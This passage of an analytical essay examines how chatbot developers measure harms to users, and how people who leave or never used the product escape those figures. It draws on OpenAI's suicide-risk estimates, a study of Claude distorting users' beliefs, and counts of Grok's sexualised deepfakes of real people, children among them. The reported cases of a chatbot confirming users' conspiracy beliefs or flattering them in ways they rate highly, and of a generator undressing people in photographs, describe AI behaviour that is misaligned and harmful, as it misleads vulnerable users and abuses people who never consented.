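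OpenAI also contacts people outside the conversation. Adults can name a trusted person whom the company may alert if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm, according to the Japanese version of its announcement, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. But human review is a bottleneck. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* (Pulitzer Center) describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

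| Signal | Whom it loses |
|---|---|
| Usage logs | People who were never users; everything that happens to a user after the last login |
| Classifier flags | People whose distress the classifier does not recognise, and those who hide it |
| Ratings | People who leave without rating, and people who liked a harmful reply |
| Complaints and shared conversations | People who do not expect the company to help |
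| Concerns raised by relatives or others | People with nobody who knows what happened |

Ratings can mislead even when everybody stays, because people may be satisfied for months with a system that is misleading them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming that strangers were conspiring against them. The most common severe cases involved distorted beliefs, and these occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average only where users had acted on Claude's advice or judgments and often regretted it.

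The same study shows how a company's rules for keeping data can determine whose experience it can track. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in rated conversations, which it keeps for longer. The share with potential for distortion rose from late 2024 to late 2025, but they point out that the people giving ratings may have changed. If Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have complained about them, and troubling conversations would have made up a larger share of those rated.

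Departures could also make a chatbot's figures overstate a harm, though this is less usual. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude before almost every action and were distressed by limits on how many messages they could send. People harmed in this way may be more likely than others to stay, in which case a survey of current users would overstate how common dependence is among everyone who has tried the product. Because one correction won't fit all harms, a developer needs to estimate separately for each harm how likely the people affected are to stay compared with other users.

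### OpenAI's figure of 0.15%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users, which would make that about 1.2 million people a week.

Small detection errors matter a great deal for something this rare. If 1,000 of a million users are having such conversations, a detector that finds 750 of them and wrongly flags 750 of the other 999,000 users will report a rate of 0.15% instead of the true 0.1%, and half of the people it flags will not be at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

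The figure also covers one week at a time. The share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people have these conversations every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people each week. Someone who had one such conversation in March, received a bad reply and quit would count only in that week's figure. OpenAI could find out how often this happens by checking how many of the people it flagged in March were still using ChatGPT in June.

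### From 0.15% to a verdict of "mitigating"

Mengesha and colleagues used this figure to estimate, in three steps, that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million in a year while conversations seeking support tripled.

1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, starting from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its American share (about 18%) and its share of web traffic to chatbots. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
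2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm each week, throughout both years and on every chatbot.
3. They multiplied by the share of replies that were bad, which they took to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Harm grew more slowly than use, so they classed the trend as "mitigating", their term for a risk that more people face but that is falling per use. They simulated the outcomes, allowing each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of about two and each estimate of use by a factor of 1.5. The trend was mitigating in 58.6% of simulations, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%. The "mitigating" classification is therefore uncertain, and even if it is right, more people could be hurt each year.

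The third step is the weakest. The shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's tests, which use conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them. OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests are "not representative of average production traffic", so the true numbers of bad replies are probably much lower than 2.4 and 4 million. The verdict could still be right if real replies improved in proportion to test scores, but OpenAI's measures give different sizes for that improvement. The share of bad replies in the tests fell 87%, from 60% to 8%. When clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations, the October model gave only 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the older model to which the 60% mostly applies.

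Other chatbots may also not have improved as much as ChatGPT did. They had about 40% of users by late 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues assumed their replies were exactly as good as ChatGPT's. The table shows the 2025 estimate recalculated under less favourable assumptions, with the 2024 figure kept at 60% bad replies.

| Assumption about 2025 | Bad replies | Share of replies that were bad | Change since 2024 |
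|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions | 4 million | 33% | −44% |
| Other chatbots (40% of users) did not improve | 5.3 million | 44% | −27% |
| All chatbots improved only in October, by the clinicians' 52% | 5.9 million | 49% | −19% |
| ChatGPT improved only in October, by 52%; others did not | 6.4 million | 53% | −11% |

The risk per conversation falls in every row, but in the last one by so little that a modest error elsewhere could reverse it.

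### Could departures overturn it?

Users leaving the platform barely affects the share of bad replies in this estimate, because that share is measured on a fixed set of test conversations.

Departures could affect the estimated number of people seeking support. OpenAI measured the 0.15% share in 2025, among people still using ChatGPT. If many people in crisis had tried it in 2024 and left after bad replies, the share then would have been higher, and the estimate for 2024 would be too low. But for the number of people in crisis using ChatGPT not to have grown at all, the 2024 share would have had to be about 0.45%, three times as high. In that extreme case, harmful conversations would have fallen from 7.2 million to 4 million, partly because the people at risk had gone. Mengesha and colleagues would then call the trend "receding", an even more favorable label.

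Departures could also have affected OpenAI's estimate that its October update cut bad replies in real conversations by 65% compared with the mid-August model, because that estimate comes from current users, but most of the improvement is probably real. If the model had not improved at all, departures could have produced the fall only if people prone to receiving bad replies were about a third as likely as others to remain after some ten weeks. Even if they were only 0.56 times as likely to remain, as Wikipedia newcomers were after a toxic comment, departures would have produced a fall of only 44%.

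Where people went after leaving ChatGPT matters more than how many left. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companion apps are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. If a teenager gave up ChatGPT because it kept suggesting a helpline and moved to a companion app that didn't, the switch would not make anyone safer. The estimate would still include his new conversations as if ChatGPT had given its improved replies in them. "Mitigating" is therefore a reasonable verdict on ChatGPT, but a doubtful one on American chatbots as a whole.

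### Counting images of people who were never users

The people shown in sexual deepfakes may never have used the image generator. But if researchers can draw a random sample of the generator's images, they can count the abusive ones without any victim coming forward.

Researchers had an unusual chance to do this with Grok, because it publishes its replies on X. The Independent reports that on 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature that could undress people in real photographs. X restricted it to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of these (65%) were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The New York Times (2026) reports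 that 101 of the sampled images were sexualised images of children, and that the centre estimated a total of more than 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, that total is between about 19,000 and 28,000, which is precise enough to act on and could not have come from a survey of children.

The best study of what happened after X introduced its limits is *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). From 19 February to 27 March 2026, the researchers used ten accounts to repeatedly collect Grok's latest public replies. They gathered about 2 million conversations, and Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A human annotator confirmed 1,526.

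That is 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations whose images the researchers could still retrieve. The share is 2.94% without the 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture. The images appeared throughout the period, so the January limits had not ended the abuse. The fall from 65% to 3% can't show how well those limits worked, because the centre classified images by how sexual they looked, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request for a sexualised image of a real person.

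Most of the images showed one person, and 81% of the people shown looked feminine. The researchers classed 23% as private individuals, but that share is very uncertain because their model assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time. Nine accounts were responsible for 20% of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 56%. X could have found these accounts in its own logs without any reports from victims.

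### What output sampling can't see

Fontana and colleagues could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations because users or X had removed them. The missing images are likely to include the worst ones. If none of these conversations were abusive, the abuse rate across all 51,477 conversations would be 3.0%, and if all of them were, it would be 5.8%. The upper bound is nearly twice the lower, although fewer than 3% of the conversations are missing images.

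The AI model also missed some cases, though Fontana and colleagues argue that these were few because it found over 98% of the abusive requests in a sample of 200 conversations that people had checked. But the model had flagged half of that sample, whereas in the full data unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by 18 to one. The results correspond to about one missed case among the sample's 100 unflagged conversations. At that proportion, all 47,398 unflagged conversations would contain about 470 more cases, which would raise the rate to around 4%. One case is too few for a firm estimate, and a larger check of unflagged conversations would give a firmer one.

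Both studies covered only what Grok posted publicly. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing people after the January limits. Output sampling also can't track copies of an image on other websites, or show whether the woman in it agreed, whether she saw it, or what she did next.

Departures can also affect this measure. Many requests start from a photograph already on X, so if women respond to the abuse by deleting their pictures or closing their accounts, Grok's users will find fewer photographs to alter, and the rate may fall. A fall in abusive images is good in itself, but X would be wrong to credit its safeguards if the cause was women removing their photographs or leaving. A monitoring team could check by counting how many women deleted photographs or closed their accounts over the same period.

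### Why do people stop using chatbots?

There is little published evidence on this, and companies do not design their figures to provide it. OpenAI says its public usage data is meant to give a consistent overall view of how people use ChatGPT, not to track individuals.

Women no longer use ChatGPT less than men, though women's lower use of AI is sometimes taken as a sign that they have had worse experiences with it. BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* reports that among users with typically masculine or feminine names, women's share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people with typically female names now account for most use worldwide.

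The gender gap among ChatGPT users closed before the October 2025 update that improved replies to people in crisis, so bad replies of that kind are unlikely to have been its main cause. Early users of a new technology are often men, which would explain much of the pattern. In some countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali, use is still concentrated among people with masculine names, but these figures can't distinguish the effect of harm from the effects of cost, access to phones or family rules. As with social media, a rising share of women doesn't show that women harmed by a chatbot have kept using it. ChatGPT's usage data also don't cover women who avoid AI tools because other people have used such tools against them.

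Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose having large panels of people use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapt or abandon the systems. This would probably explain many ordinary departures. It would be less informative about serious harm, because the panels would use substitute tasks to protect participants from danger and sensitive content.

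### What a monitoring plan could add

The most valuable measure to add is retention by group, above all by whether someone was harmed. Suppose a developer identifies 2,000 people who received a bad reply during a crisis and 2,000 who received a good one. Three months later, 900 of the first group and 1,200 of the second are still active, so relative retention is 0.75. Even if most people who stop using a chatbot are bored, busy or prefer a rival, such departures occur in both groups, so the comparison largely accounts for them. A company that already has classifiers and account records would need little engineering work to track this.

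This comparison could pose a large privacy risk because a company has to link signs of suicidal thoughts to accounts for months. A leak of that list would be terrible for the people on it. Sharma and colleagues analysed single conversations because privacy rules prevented them from following users. A company could reduce the risk by using a small random sample, keeping only the totals and deleting the list on a fixed date.

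Recording sex or ethnicity is harder to justify. On the hypothetical 2,000-person platform, weighting by sex corrected almost none of the error. OpenAI infers users' gender from first names instead of asking, and leaves out names that are not typically masculine or feminine. Inferring ethnicity the same way would produce many mistakes and create a sensitive record that nobody agreed to. A developer should start by recording harm and leave ethnicity to outside surveys, where people can choose whether to answer.

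**Denominators fixed at first use** would keep people who leave in the calculation. For example, a developer would take everyone who signed up in March and report what share had been harmed by September, whether or not they were still active. OpenAI already follows a sample of new accounts over time to measure how use grows, and reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. But it excludes users it has banned, and it does not explain in its note on the method how it treats people who have stopped. If half of a group quit and the rest sent 50% more messages, average use across the whole group would fall by 25%.

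Tracking banned and paused accounts matters more for safety than for growth. Constantin reports that OpenAI may pause the accounts of people whose chats show a fixation on violence. Each pause removes a high-risk user from the active population, so the measured rate of dangerous conversations can fall even if that person continues them elsewhere. Keeping paused users in the denominator and reporting them separately would avoid this. The main objections are that results take months and that someone who returns with a new account is counted as one departure and one new user.

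**Exit questions** are the cheapest measure. A company could ask people who delete an account why they are leaving, with "something harmful happened" among the answers. But most people who leave just stop opening the app, so they would never see the question. Careless answers would also distort the results. If 20 of 1,000 respondents had left because of harm, and 2% of the other 980 ticked that answer by mistake, about half of the reported cases would be false. Exit questions are therefore better for finding kinds of harm the developer hadn't thought of than for measuring how common harm is. Interviewing a random sample of lapsed users, as described earlier, would cover more people.

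**Reporting channels open to non-users** are essential for image generators. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself should be able to report it without an account, and companies should publish how many of these reports they receive and how quickly they act. Anthropic already has procedures for concerns about users that reach it through third parties. The main drawbacks are staffing costs and the risk of false reports, since somebody could claim to be the person in a picture to get it removed. Requiring identity documents would deter that, but a frightened person would then have to give more personal data to the company involved.

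A reporting channel doesn't help if nobody acts on the reports. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. Over three weeks, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but quickly removed those reported as copyright violations. A low report count in such a system would mostly reflect people giving up on reporting.

**Outside surveys** can reach people no developer has on file. They cost the most for rare harms. If 0.15% of users have conversations about suicidal planning in a week, a survey of 5,000 users would find only about seven or eight such people. Surveys are therefore better suited to more common experiences, such as quitting a chatbot because of something it said.

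Developers would also need to keep the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that companies retain activity logs and information about how a system was set up, and give them to incident investigators on request. Investigators could then examine a case after the harmed person had left. But keeping these records conflicts with the right to have one's data deleted, and a person who leaves in distress may want the transcript erased. A reasonable compromise would be to ask departing users who have reported harm whether the company may keep the relevant conversation for a limited time.

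### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this kind of monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Neither duty is in full effect yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

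Most general-purpose chatbots fall under different rules. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models, those that pose "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, calls for monitoring after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to analyse the data, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

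American state laws are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a handful of developers. These companies must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, but they do not have to make the reports public. Neither law would require a report about a chatbot that drove away thousands of distressed people one at a time.

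None of these laws requires information about people who have stopped using a system. The Code is the easiest place to start because it already calls for internal and external evidence without specifying how companies should gather it. The AI Office could ask companies to report, for each serious harm they track, how many of the people affected were still using the system three months later.
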